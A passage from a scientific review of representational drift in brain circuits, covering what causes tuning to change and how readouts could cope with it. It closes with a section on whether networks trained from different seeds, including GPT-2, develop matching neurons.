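Another prediction is that drift should increase if Hebbian learning stops. An earlier study seems to contradict this. Preferred orientation changed more over about eight days of normal vision than over the next eight or so days in darkness, and the team concluded that experience destabilises tuning. The goggle researchers point out that the normal period always came first, when responses may still have been adjusting to repeated testing. They also accept that darkness could engage processes that their model lacks. An experiment that blocked Hebbian plasticity directly, by interfering with the NMDA receptors it often depends on, would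 be easier to interpret than another period of darkness.

Results from the hippocampus also seem to conflict with the claim that experience stabilises tuning, because tuning there changes more when an animal spends more time exploring a familiar place. Morales and colleagues suggest that timescale explains the difference. Over a few hours, learning moves a population towards its learned response, which looks like extra change. Over weeks, learning repeatedly returns the population to that response, which limits drift. If they are right, any claim that experience stabilises tuning needs to specify a brain area and a time interval.

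Evidence from the mouse auditory cortex supports the idea that drift combines random and Hebbian changes. *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning* (Eppler, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines two kinds of correlation between neurons there. Two neurons have a high signal correlation if they respond to the same sounds, and a high noise correlation if their activity fluctuates together when the sound stays the same. In a summary of a talk about the work, Eppler reports that signal correlations predict later noise correlations. Hebbian learning would have this effect, because neurons that respond to the same sounds are often active together and would become more strongly connected.

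Simple linear models reproduced the pattern only if they included both Hebbian-like learning and random changes in inputs or synapses. This is better evidence than a match in the speed of drift because the pattern concerns the order of changes. It does not rule out more complicated models that need only one of the two processes.

### Storing new memories

An animal that performs one task for a month also learns many other things. If new memories share some synapses with old ones, storing them will alter the old responses even if the old memories remain intact. Devalle and colleagues argue in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* that this may make drift unavoidable, because continually overwriting synapses gradually makes activity patterns less alike.

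Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, examined this in artificial networks that learned one task after another. After each task, they measured the network's hidden responses to the same images from the first task. They compared ways of preventing forgetting. In *replay*, the network continues to train on stored examples of old tasks, but its weights can change freely. In *elastic weight consolidation*, a penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for old tasks.

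With replay, the image network still performed well on old tasks, but its responses to the first task's images changed further with each new task. A strong penalty on weight changes kept those responses nearly constant, but the network then learned later tasks badly. A network that learned 18 simple cognitive tasks with replay showed a similar pattern. It was at least 95% accurate in almost every test of a task it had learned, but its activity patterns for the first task correlated at only 0.59 between the most distant checkpoints. A unit's average activity changed less than the timing of that activity within a trial.

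In these networks, drift depends on how much the network learns between measurements. If the same is true of animals, teaching an animal something new should speed up drift in its responses to an old task. Two mice learned new cues in Driscoll and colleagues' experiment, but their tuning drifted from day to day at about the same rate as before. This may be because a new cue adds little to everything else a mouse learns in a day. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) notes that only a few studies have directly investigated how learning new tasks affects drift.

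Si and Qin also found that later layers of the image network drifted faster than early ones, but Deitch and colleagues found that the mouse's primary visual cortex was less stable than an area that receives its output. The comparison is loose, since the network's layers do not correspond closely to areas of the mouse brain and Deitch and colleagues measured change over shorter periods. Still, the simulation doesn't explain the difference between those two areas.

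### Does the shape of drift reveal its cause?

Different causes of drift may move population activity in different directions. Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* to compare drift in mice with drift in image-recognition networks. They analysed Allen Institute recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice that either watched a film or licked when a picture changed.

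For each stimulus, researchers compared the average response in an earlier session with that in a later one, and identified the directions in which responses varied most within the earlier session. Drift was greatest along these directions and usually went against them. As a result, the most active neurons tended to become less active, while others became more active.

The researchers then trained networks to classify small photographs and continued training after accuracy had levelled off. The random choice of training examples caused very little drift by itself. This is consistent with the tiny rates in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formula, although their network was much simpler. Aitken and colleagues next added one of five kinds of noise to the layer before the output. They added random numbers to its activity or to its weight updates, multiplied its activity by random numbers, or temporarily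 removed random weights or hidden neurons. Removing hidden neurons, known as *node dropout*, produced drift most like that in the mice. They conclude that noise like dropout, combined with continued learning, may cause drift in the brain.

Their result shows that dropout can produce drift of this shape, but several other processes might too. Removing mainly the most variable hidden neurons fitted the mouse data about as well, even though it removed an average of 17 neurons at a time instead of 42. The brain could produce a similar effect by inhibiting its most active neurons to save energy. Morales and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their model, which contains no dropout, reproduces a related alignment between drift and variability in the parietal cortex.

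Part of the pattern may also be statistical. If a population's overall activity stays constant, neurons chosen because they were unusually active on one day will tend to be less active on another. A fall in the activity of the most active neurons is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause, though this effect would not explain why dropout matched the mouse data better than other noise did.

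The networks also matched the mice partly because Aitken and colleagues set the strength of each kind of noise to the value that gave the best match. Even then, a classifier could perfectly distinguish a network's responses at two stages of training, but it could distinguish two mouse sessions only 68% of the time with the film and 74% in one comparison from the picture task. The mouse responses also changed by less than one extra degree for each additional day between sessions. Much of the difference between sessions may therefore be variation that doesn't accumulate, which the usual definition of drift would exclude.

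Showing that dropout causes drift would require an intervention. Aitken and colleagues suggest that chandelier cells, which inhibit many nearby excitatory neurons, could silence neurons at random. If so, reducing that inhibition for several weeks should slow drift and change its direction as the networks predict.

### Does drift have a function?

Some researchers think drift is useful, while others think it is a by-product of synapses having to stay changeable. Knowing what causes drift would not settle this question, because evolution could have put random synaptic change to use.

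One proposal is that drift helps the brain record when events happened. If the active neurons change gradually, memories formed on the same day will share more neurons than memories formed a month apart, and the overlap could indicate the time between them. In the hippocampal recordings of Ziv et al., fewer cells recur as the interval grows, so the overlap does contain information about elapsed time. But any change that accumulates will produce this pattern. To show that the brain uses the overlap, experimenters would need to slow drift and find that animals become worse at judging when events occurred or in what order.

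Another proposal is that drift makes room for new learning by releasing neurons from old memories. Aitken and colleagues see a sign of this in the parietal cortex, where neurons that had recently responded to old cues were more likely than others to take on a new one. The finding could equally mean that some neurons are excitable and readily join any memory, in which case drift need not have helped them take on the new cue.

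Si and Qin provide a more direct test in artificial networks. They trained a network with replay and penalized changes in its hidden responses to the first task. As they increased the penalty, drift fell and accuracy on the first task remained high, but the network became worse at learning new tasks. But the penalty also restricted weight changes that the new tasks needed, so it may have harmed learning directly. Si and Qin accept that drift could either support learning or only accompany it, and that another way of suppressing drift might impair learning less.

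Drift might also improve memories the brain already has. Natrajan and Fitzgerald modelled a network whose output stayed perfect while its weights moved at random among solutions, which separated the effects of drift from those of learning. They found that drift could make memories more robust and make the activity patterns for different memories less alike, which reduces interference between them. Aitken and colleagues suggest a related benefit, because dropout helps artificial networks avoid overfitting, or learning their training examples too specifically. Their suggestion depends on the brain using something like dropout, and neither argument shows that an animal with less drift would remember worse.

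The models of the visual and auditory cortex make it more plausible that drift is a by-product in those areas. In both, Hebbian learning counteracts random synaptic change, and Eppler and colleagues propose that this learning prevents the network from deteriorating. The learning is useful in these models, and drift is the change that remains despite it. This is not decisive, because a brain that benefited from drift might still need to limit it.

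Experimenters may soon be able to test these ideas in animals. GoodSmith and colleagues reduced drift in the hippocampus by inhibiting cells in the dentate gyrus. A follow-up could test whether mice with reduced drift match other mice in how quickly they learn new environments and how well they remember old ones. The dentate gyrus also contributes to learning, so the experimenters would need to inhibit it between learning sessions and restore its normal activity before testing.

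## How could downstream neurons keep reading a changing code?

A downstream neuron receives activity from other neurons but no separate information about what that activity represents. If its input drops when a mouse enters a familiar corridor, the corridor may have changed, or the neurons that used to respond there may have stopped responding. The neuron's output should change in the first case and stay the same in the second, but the drop in input can be identical in both. Micou and O'Leary call this a fundamental ambiguity for any circuit that reads a drifting population. Theories of readout differ mainly in what else they assume the neuron can use.

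### How far can a fixed readout get?

The neuron may need nothing else if some fixed set of weights works despite the drift. Rule and colleagues looked for such weights in the recordings of Driscoll and colleagues, whose mice ran a familiar virtual T-maze while neurons in the parietal cortex changed their tuning. They estimated the mouse's position, speed and heading from weighted sums of the neurons' activity,

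estimate = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *x*₁ is the activity of neuron 1 and *w*₁ is its weight. They chose this form because a single downstream neuron with input from a few hundred parietal neurons could compute roughly the same sum.

Within a day, the decoder's estimate of the mouse's position was off by an average of 47 cm in a 4.5 m maze, compared with about 1.5 m for guessing. Around ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode fairly well on any one day, but the best ten kept changing. In no mouse did more than 1% of neurons stay among the most useful 10% throughout. Even neurons that kept their preferred location varied from day to day in how reliably they signalled it, so a fixed weight on such a neuron could become too large or too small.

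A decoder fitted to one day's data became less accurate on more distant days. Rule and colleagues then fitted a single set of weights to all of a mouse's sessions, which covered 7 to 15 days, using the 101 to 146 neurons they could identify in every session. This combined decoder was slightly but significantly less accurate than decoders fitted afresh each day.

The result shows that suitable weights existed, not that a synapse could have found them, because the fit used every session at once.

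*eLife* initially rejected the paper by Rule and colleagues, for reasons given in the published reviews. One reviewer thought the success of a combined decoder was "very nearly a mathematical necessity". Because few parietal neurons are active at once, the decoder could rely on some neurons for the early sessions and others for the later ones. The reviewers also objected that the main evidence came from a single mouse.

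In response, the researchers extended the analysis to four mice (a fifth had too few identifiable neurons) and compared the real neurons with simulated populations whose relationship to the mouse's position drifted at random. They matched each simulation to a mouse on how sparse the activity was and how quickly single-day decoders failed. In all four mice, the combined decoder worked substantially better on the real neurons than on the simulated ones. Sparse activity alone therefore cannot explain its success, though four mice from one experiment is a small sample.

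Downstream neurons can therefore read the code more easily under real drift than under random drift, even though real drift overlaps more with the directions of population activity that carry information about the task. Rule and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing the direction of drift with the directions in which activity changed as the mouse moved through the maze. On their scale, a random direction scores 0 on average, and perfect alignment with the strongest direction scores 1. Real drift scored 0.15 on average, while random drift rarely scored above 0.07. Drift that avoided these directions would have scored below 0. The scores are not percentages, so they do not give the share of drift that falls outside the null space, the set of changes that leave a readout's output unaffected.

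The fixed decoder may work as well as it does because drift occurs along relatively few directions. In three of the four mice, simulated drift confined to 14 to 26 directions, around a fifth of those available, harmed the combined decoder about as much as real drift did. A decoder fitted to all the sessions can give those directions little weight. But Rule and colleagues expect the parietal code to reconfigure entirely over months, in which case every fixed readout would eventually fail.

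### Correcting the weights with an error signal

The next question is how much the weights would have to change. Rule and colleagues first estimated this without assuming any mechanism. They fitted separate weights for each session while penalising differences between successive sessions, by minimising

(1 − *λ*) × decoding error + *λ* × squared change in weights.

With *λ* = 0, each session gets its own best weights. As *λ* approaches 1, the weights become the same in every session. In the study, weight changes of about 12 to 25% per session were enough to match the accuracy of daily refitting.

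This calculation also uses all the sessions at once, so they then tested a rule that works as the data arrive. The *least mean squares* rule, which dates from the early 1960s, changes each weight after every sample of activity by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *η* × (true value − estimate) × *x*ᵢ,

where *η* is a small learning rate. Suppose a neuron that used to fire near the end of the maze falls silent and another starts firing there. The estimated position is now too low whenever the mouse is near the end, so the rule increases the weights of the neurons active at those moments, including the new one. A synapse needs only its own input and the size of the error.

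With this rule, the weights changed by about 10% per day across the four mice. In the mouse shown in detail, the position error was within 3% of the combined decoder's, while a decoder that stopped learning after the first two sessions deteriorated. To do as well on the simulation with random drift, the rule had to change the weights by 93% per day.

A readout neuron with more inputs would need smaller changes at each synapse. With a pool of 1,238 neurons from different mice, the necessary change fell below 4% per day. That figure may be too low, because neurons in one brain share some of their random fluctuations, and pooling neurons from several brains removes this shared noise.

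The rule also needs the true position at every moment. In the analysis, the computer that ran the virtual maze supplied it. An animal would need another source, and Rule and colleagues suggest two. One is a mismatch between the brain's representation and what the senses reveal about the task, as when a mouse reaches a wall sooner than expected. The other is a mismatch between what one circuit predicts and what another does. Nobody has yet shown that either signal corrects the readout of the parietal cortex.

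*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reduces the number of weights that an error signal has to correct. In its simulations, a rule that needs no teaching signal tracks the few directions in which the activity of 100 or more neurons varies most. The error signal then adjusts only one weight per direction, usually three in total, instead of one per neuron. This makes the weight updates smaller and learning less sensitive to mistakes in that signal. The method still needs a teaching signal, and it works only if the main directions change slowly enough for the first rule to keep up. It also uses information that a single synapse would not have, and the researchers describe it as an abstraction of what synapses might achieve together.

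### Readouts that use their own output as a teacher

A readout neuron with many inputs still responds roughly correctly after one of them changes, and it might use this response to correct that input's outdated weight. Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, modeled this process using two mechanisms known from real neurons. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and *homeostasis* keeps a neuron's overall activity near a set level.

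Homeostasis alone is not enough. In the model, the readout neuron adjusts its sensitivity *γ* and its threshold, which *β* controls, by

Δ*γ* ∝ *σ*₀ − *σ* and Δ*β* ∝ *μ*₀ − *μ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its firing rate, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are their values before drift began. A neuron tuned to one place fires strongly there and little elsewhere, so its firing rate varies a great deal. As its inputs drift, it loses the combination of signals that used to drive it at that place, and both its firing and this variation decline. Raising the sensitivity compensates at first. Eventually nothing remains of the original input pattern, and the more sensitive neuron starts responding to whichever place happens to drive it most. It then has a healthy firing rate and the wrong tuning.

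Rule and O'Leary therefore used the shortfall in variation to control Hebbian learning. Each weight changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ ∝ *δ*(⟨*x*ᵢ*y*⟩ − *cw*ᵢ) − *ρw*ᵢ.

Here *y* is the readout neuron's output, and ⟨*x*ᵢ*y*⟩ is the average product of input and output over all places, which is large if the two are active together. The constants *c* and *ρ* make weights decay. The factor *δ* is a running total of the shortfall, *σ*₀ − *σ*, with the old total halved before each addition. When the neuron's firing varies as much as it used to, *δ* falls to zero and learning stops, apart from the small decay set by *ρ*.

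An example shows how this shifts a neuron's response onto new inputs. Suppose a linear readout neuron receives three inputs that respond to stimulus A, each with a weight of 1, and a silent fourth input with a weight of 0. A is present half the time, so the output alternates between 3 and 0 and has a standard deviation of 1.5. Then input 3 stops responding to A and input 4 starts. The neuron's response to A falls to 2, the standard deviation of its output falls to 1, and *δ* becomes 0.5.

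| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Response to A after drift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of input × output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in weight (*c* = 1, *ρ* = 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| New weight | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output to A is now 2.5, and further updates bring it back towards 3. Inputs 1 and 2 kept responding to A long enough to train input 4, which can later help train a replacement for input 1. If all three original inputs had stopped responding to A at once, the output would have been zero and the neuron would have had nothing to learn from. The neuron can therefore keep responding to A through a complete change of inputs, but only if the inputs change a few at a time.

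Rule and O'Leary simulated one readout neuron with 100 drifting inputs. With the Hebbian rule, the neuron kept its preferred place while the inputs changed completely twice, but with homeostasis alone, its preference shifted to an unrelated place.

The rule works less well in a population of readout neurons that together cover all places. Some places cause more variation in the inputs than others, and Hebbian learning favours these, so over many rounds of drift the readout neurons lose their original tuning. The researchers added competition by dividing each neuron's output by the average output of the population. This keeps the neurons' preferences spread out but doesn't tie a particular neuron to a particular place, so the neurons can exchange preferences, and anything further downstream would then face the same drift problem.

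To prevent such exchanges, the model needs a lasting record of how the readout neurons used to fire relative to one another. Rule and O'Leary stored this record in the connections among the readout neurons themselves. In one version, the neurons' internal state *z* follows

*τ* d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + *A*(*y*ᶠ − *ŷ*),

where *y*ᶠ is the output that the drifting inputs would produce by themselves, *ŷ* is the output that the current state *z* predicts, and *τ* sets the speed. The table of connections *A* contains the covariances between the neurons' inputs during the original training, so neurons that used to be active together now excite one another. Suppose three readout neurons prefer neighbouring places and drift has weakened the input to the middle one. When the mouse passes, the other two raise its activity. That restored activity then guides Hebbian learning at its own synapses.

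With these connections, the readout neurons kept their tuning through input changes that made the simpler versions lose theirs. They also tolerated random changes of about 8% per day in their input weights, whereas changes much above 1% destabilised the versions without these connections.

The model can still fail in several ways:

- The circuit may reactivate the relevant activity too rarely, so that drift becomes too large to correct between rehearsals.
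- Homeostasis may be too weak. Errors in the neurons' predictions then pass into the weights and reinforce themselves.
- The environment may look the same from every angle. On a circular track, every readout neuron's preference can slowly rotate by the same amount, because this leaves the relations between neurons unchanged. A T-maze has no such symmetry.
- The connections in *A* may drift too. The model holds them constant and does not explain how they would change if the animal learned something new.

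The model therefore explains how a stable population could read a drifting one, but it assumes that a stable population exists. That assumption is reasonable if some parts of the brain are stable, as recordings from the motor cortex and striatum of well-practised rats suggest, but the model would be less helpful if every area drifted.

In *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability*, an output neuron with changeable synapses also keeps decoding a memory while the neurons that store it are replaced. Both results come from simulations. Rule and O'Leary say experiments still have to confirm their central assumption, that shortfalls in a neuron's activity control how fast it learns.

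### Why occasional jumps are easier to follow

A readout that relies on activity alone has to distinguish changes in tuning from noise. Micou and O'Leary show that how well it can do this depends on how individual neurons drift, even if the population as a whole changes equally fast. In their simulation, each neuron prefers one direction, like a neuron that responds when an animal faces north. Each day, every neuron's preference shifts slightly in *gradual* drift, while in *sudden* drift a few neurons take on a random new preference and the rest keep theirs.

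For a fair comparison, gradual shifts and sudden jumps in preference were matched on the number of days until a fixed decoder came within 5% of chance. For example, the decoder takes 50 days to reach that point if every neuron's preference shifts by a typical 19 degrees each day, or if about 6% of neurons jump to a new preference each day.

Their adaptive decoder receives the true directions on the first day only. After that, it uses the fact that neurons with similar preferences tend to be active together. These correlations reveal how far apart two neurons' preferences are, but not which way either one points. If every preference turned by 30 degrees, the correlations would stay the same. The decoder therefore also uses its estimates from the previous day, and chooses the new preferences *θ* that maximise

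log *g*(*X*, *θ*) + Σ log *f*(*θ*ᵢ, *θ̂*ᵢ).

The first term measures how well the preferences explain today's activity *X*. The second adds up, over all neurons, how probable each change from yesterday's estimate *θ̂*ᵢ is, given the kind of drift.

A decoder can track a neuron's preference more easily when it jumps than when it drifts by small steps. A shift of 19 degrees changes the neuron's correlations with other neurons only slightly, and a day's noise can have the same effect. The decoder then either mistakes noise for drift or misses real drift, and the errors accumulate because each day's estimate depends on the last. A neuron that jumps usually stops firing with its old partners and starts firing with others, and noise rarely produces that pattern. The neurons that have not moved provide a reference for finding its new preference. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a neuron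 with a badly wrong estimate looks like one that has just jumped.

For the same population size and overall drift rate, the adaptive decoder always tracked sudden drift more accurately than gradual drift. This was still true when Micou and O'Leary instead matched the two kinds of drift by how much they degraded a fixed decoder after one day. Larger populations made both kinds easier to track. A circuit with gradual drift would need more neurons or slower drift to be equally reliable.

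Each version of the decoder used the correct formula *f* for the drift it faced. A real circuit would need some form of this information built into its learning rules. The researchers present the decoder as a best case that real synapses could approach, not as a description of how synapses work.

They then looked for jumps in the parietal recordings of Driscoll and colleagues and in the visual cortex recordings of Marks and Goard. For pairs of neurons whose activity was strongly correlated in the later of two sessions, they calculated

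Δ*C* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / *C*₂,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the correlations in the earlier and later sessions. A pair that was equally correlated before scores 0, and a pair that was previously uncorrelated scores 1. With sudden drift, a cluster of pairs appears near 1 after a single day. With gradual drift, the cluster moves towards 1 over several days.

In the best fit to the recordings, jumps accounted for about 74% of the tuning changes in the parietal cortex and 58% of those in the visual cortex during movies, each with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Micou and O'Leary had predicted more jumps where drift is faster, and the parietal cortex drifts faster. However, the difference between the areas could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.127), and the mice were doing different things in the two experiments.

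The share of jumps is also uncertain within each area. Sessions in the visual cortex were a week apart, so several small changes between two sessions could look like one large one. In either area, software that matched the wrong cell would create a false jump, although the analysis used only confidently matched neurons. Even if the jumps are real, we can't conclude that the brain favours them because they help the readout, since small synaptic changes can also cause them.

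### Groups that exchange members

Another theory starts from the idea that the brain stores a memory in an *assembly*, a group of strongly connected neurons that tend to fire together. In the usual version, the same neurons belong to the assembly for as long as the memory lasts. Kossio and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an assembly can replace all its neurons and still preserve the memory. In their model, random activity or the turnover of synapses causes neurons to move between assemblies, gradually enough that plasticity can keep each assembly's inputs and outputs consistent.

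For example, a neuron that joins an assembly fires whenever the assembly does, so Hebbian learning strengthens the connections it receives from the assembly's inputs and those it sends to the neurons the assembly drives. A neuron that leaves loses these connections through the same process. After enough exchanges, none of the original neurons remain, but the same stimulus still activates the assembly and the assembly still produces the same response.

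This resembles the way a self-healing readout replaces its inputs, but here the neurons in the inputs, the assembly and the outputs can all change. It applies most naturally to separate memories, such as whether a particular sound predicts a shock. Rule and O'Leary note that position in a maze is continuous, so a readout has to preserve the order of places as well as keep groups apart.

*Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* shows that drift in such a network can depend on how strongly its synapses change. STDP, or spike-timing-dependent plasticity, is a learning rule based on the order in which two neurons spike. The assemblies kept the same neurons when the learning rate was low, but eventually exchanged all of them when only the rate was raised. An observer could still follow an assembly by comparing its neurons over short intervals, since most of them stayed from one interval to the next.

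A label such as "the memory of the tone" would then still apply to the assembly, even as it stopped applying to each neuron in turn. An experimenter who recorded only at the start and end might find no neurons in common and conclude that the memory had moved or disappeared. To show that it was the same assembly, the experimenter would need recordings from in between, or evidence about the assembly's inputs and outputs.

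Single neurons in these models tend to change abruptly. Goedeke, Klos and colleagues (2022) describe neurons that stay in one assembly for long periods, then switch quickly to another. This is close to the sudden drift that Micou and O'Leary found easiest to track, and it arises even though nothing in the models favors easier readout.

### Aligning activity across days

Engineers face the same readout problem in *brain-computer interfaces*, which convert recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor or a robotic arm. The recorded activity changes from day to day, partly because neurons change and partly because electrodes move or fail. The simplest remedy is to recalibrate, which means the user tries to move the cursor to known targets and the engineer refits the decoder to the resulting activity. The known targets provide an error signal for correcting the decoder, but recalibrating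 interrupts normal use.

A different approach is to look for patterns of joint activity that persist even if the recorded neurons do not. Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, studied monkeys that repeated a reaching task for up to two years. They reduced each day's recordings from the motor and sensory cortex to a few dimensions that captured most of the shared variation between neurons. They then used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds the combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the low-dimensional activity on two days, the method finds transformations *M*₁ and *M*₂ that make

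*M*₁*L*₁ and *M*₂*L*₂

as similar as possible. After this alignment, a decoder from one day could predict movement on another, even though decoders that used the recorded neurons directly had deteriorated substantially.

The result shows that the shared pattern of activity during a reach can persist when the recorded neurons change. It is weaker evidence about drift in single neurons, because electrodes that lose one cell and pick up its neighbour would give the same result. The rotations that Peters and colleagues used to align maze activity have a similar limitation.

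Canonical correlation analysis also requires the experimenter to pair moments on one day with corresponding moments on the other, such as reaches to the same target. Degenhart and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Stabilization of a brain–computer interface* by aligning the main patterns of joint activity without information about where the monkey wanted to move the cursor. Monkeys regained good control of the cursor after severe disruptions to the recorded signals. A decoder can therefore sometimes follow changes in its input without a teaching signal. However, the method needed some electrodes to keep carrying the same signals, much as a self-healing readout relies on inputs that have not yet changed.

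Choosing the right neurons might also help. In *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, Heiney (2026) suggests that a link between neurons' stability and the redundancy of their information could improve long-term decoding in these interfaces.

### Does the brain use any of these methods?

An engineer can store the first day's recordings and compare them with today's, but a brain circuit would have to keep an equivalent record in its synapses, such as the connections among readout neurons in Rule and O'Leary's model. They argue that neural circuits may continually recalibrate much as brain-computer interfaces do, though so far this is an analogy. The successful decoders show that enough information survives drift for a suitable readout to use, and the simulations show that fairly simple learning rules could find such a readout. Neither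 shows that a particular downstream neuron learns or uses one.

Micou and O'Leary call for simultaneous recordings of a drifting population and the population that reads it. If experimenters could also measure the strength of the synapses between the two, they could test whether a synapse weakens after its input neuron loses a response and strengthens after another neuron gains it. Synapses would not follow this pattern if the readout were fixed. If the downstream neurons drifted as well, experimenters would have to follow the code further towards the muscles to find where, if anywhere, it becomes stable.

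A break from the task might distinguish between the adaptive readouts. Driscoll and colleagues' mice made almost no mistakes on the first few trials of a day, so any correction needed for overnight drift had either already happened or was too small to affect the choice between left and right. After several weeks away from the maze, a readout that depends on errors during the task should perform badly at first and improve with practice. A self-healing readout could remain accurate if the brain reactivated the maze activity during the break, for instance in sleep. Experimenters could disrupt that reactivation in some mice and compare their first trials back in the maze with those of undisturbed mice.

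## Do networks trained from different random seeds develop the same units?

Researchers can test whether a labelled unit has a counterpart in another network by training the same artificial network again with a different random seed. In the language models compared this way, few hidden neurons have a close counterpart. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recur more often, but the rate depends on the model, the type of SAE and the rule for matching latents.

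To compare hidden neurons, researchers retrain the whole network. But in the SAE experiments described below, they keep one trained language model and retrain only the autoencoder that analyses it. Because the model is the same, any difference between two sets of latents comes from the analysis.

### Matching neurons by their activity

Neuron 12 in one network has no special relation to neuron 12 in another, because reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the output. Researchers therefore match neurons by activity. They give both networks the same inputs and calculate how strongly each neuron's activations correlate with those of every neuron in the other network.

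Researchers can match each neuron in one network to the neuron in the other with which it correlates most, even if several neurons share that match, or they can require a one-to-one pairing with the highest possible total correlation. The results differ when one network has more neurons that respond to a subject than the other. If one has six neurons that respond to faces and the other has five, all six may have a good match under the first method, but a one-to-one pairing matches one of them with an almost unrelated neuron.

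Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried both methods on four image-recognition networks that differed only in their initial weights. The networks' accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%, but in the first layer, 17% of the units in one network had no match in another with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The best and worst matches were much the same when the researchers used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

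A unit that matches no single unit in another network might still match a combination of them. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty for using many of them. Predictions were fairly good using an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but divide them between units differently. In the later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not explain why. The evidence for shared subspaces therefore comes mainly from the two layers where single units already matched best.

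### The few neurons that recur in GPT-2

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 that other researchers had trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models.

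A layer has thousands of neurons, so some high correlations are likely even if the networks have no individual neurons in common. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the other network's neurons at random, in what is approximately a rotation of the layer's activity, and repeated the search. They then calculated

excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing.

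A neuron whose best match averaged 0.80 before mixing and 0.25 afterward would score 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons that scored above 0.5 *universal*. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified (about 1.3%). The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but rose to 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2.

The researchers acknowledge that no principle determines where the threshold should be, and the choice greatly affects the result. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 11.3% of neurons in the smallest GPT-2 were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6, three quarters of the way through training. Their figure at 0.5 is slightly higher than that of Gurnee and colleagues, possibly because they compared the networks in pairs and used less text. In both studies, most neurons fell well short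 of a close match.

The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are usually silent but occasionally respond strongly, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The researchers inspected many of them and used several hundred automated tests to sort them into families. Neurons in the largest family each respond to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter, the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responds mainly to that letter.

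Near the end of the network, almost all universal neurons have a clear effect on the prediction. For example, one raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Others lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as those containing an opening bracket. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that raise probabilities become more common after the halfway point, and those that lower them become more common at the very end. So the layers have a similar mix of roles in each model, even though most individual neurons have no close match.

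Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on a last-layer neuron that has almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the model's predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They found a similar neuron in the smallest GPT-2. They caution that forcing a neuron to an artificial value doesn't prove that the model uses it to express uncertainty.

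Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter more than others by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Many of the neurons that detect single words are in the first two layers, so removing them may deprive later layers of basic information about the text. They also report that removing all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 hardly needs about 94% of its hidden neurons, which is hard to believe. Elsewhere they describe the non-universal neurons as controls, so they may have removed only a sample. Comparing equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layers would be more convincing.

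Networks with few universal neurons may still have learned the same things, since two networks could represent the same concept across different combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues take the scarcity of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour.

### Shared axes or only shared subspaces?

If two networks represent the same things in different combinations of neurons, they share a subspace but not its axes. Researchers can check this by aligning the networks' activity in increasingly flexible ways. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes alignment by reordering the units, by rotating and rescaling the activity, or by any linear transformation. If rotation gives a much better match than reordering, the networks differ mainly in their axes.

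Another test is to rotate one network's activity away from its axes. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation should not change, on average, how well single units match those in another network. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) applied a gradual rotation to image-recognition networks and concluded that their axes align more than expected by chance, even across different architectures and training data.

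*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. After the best possible reordering, neurons in two trained networks matched less well than those in two untrained networks, except when the networks were very narrow. However, the two studies used different baselines. Trained networks can match better on their own axes than on rotated ones and still match less well than untrained networks do. Untrained networks may match well if many of their neurons respond to a simple property such as brightness.

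The second study also rotated a trained network's activity and found that retraining could not recover the lost accuracy, much as Godfrey and colleagues had. A network can therefore depend on its particular axes even if another training run would produce different ones.

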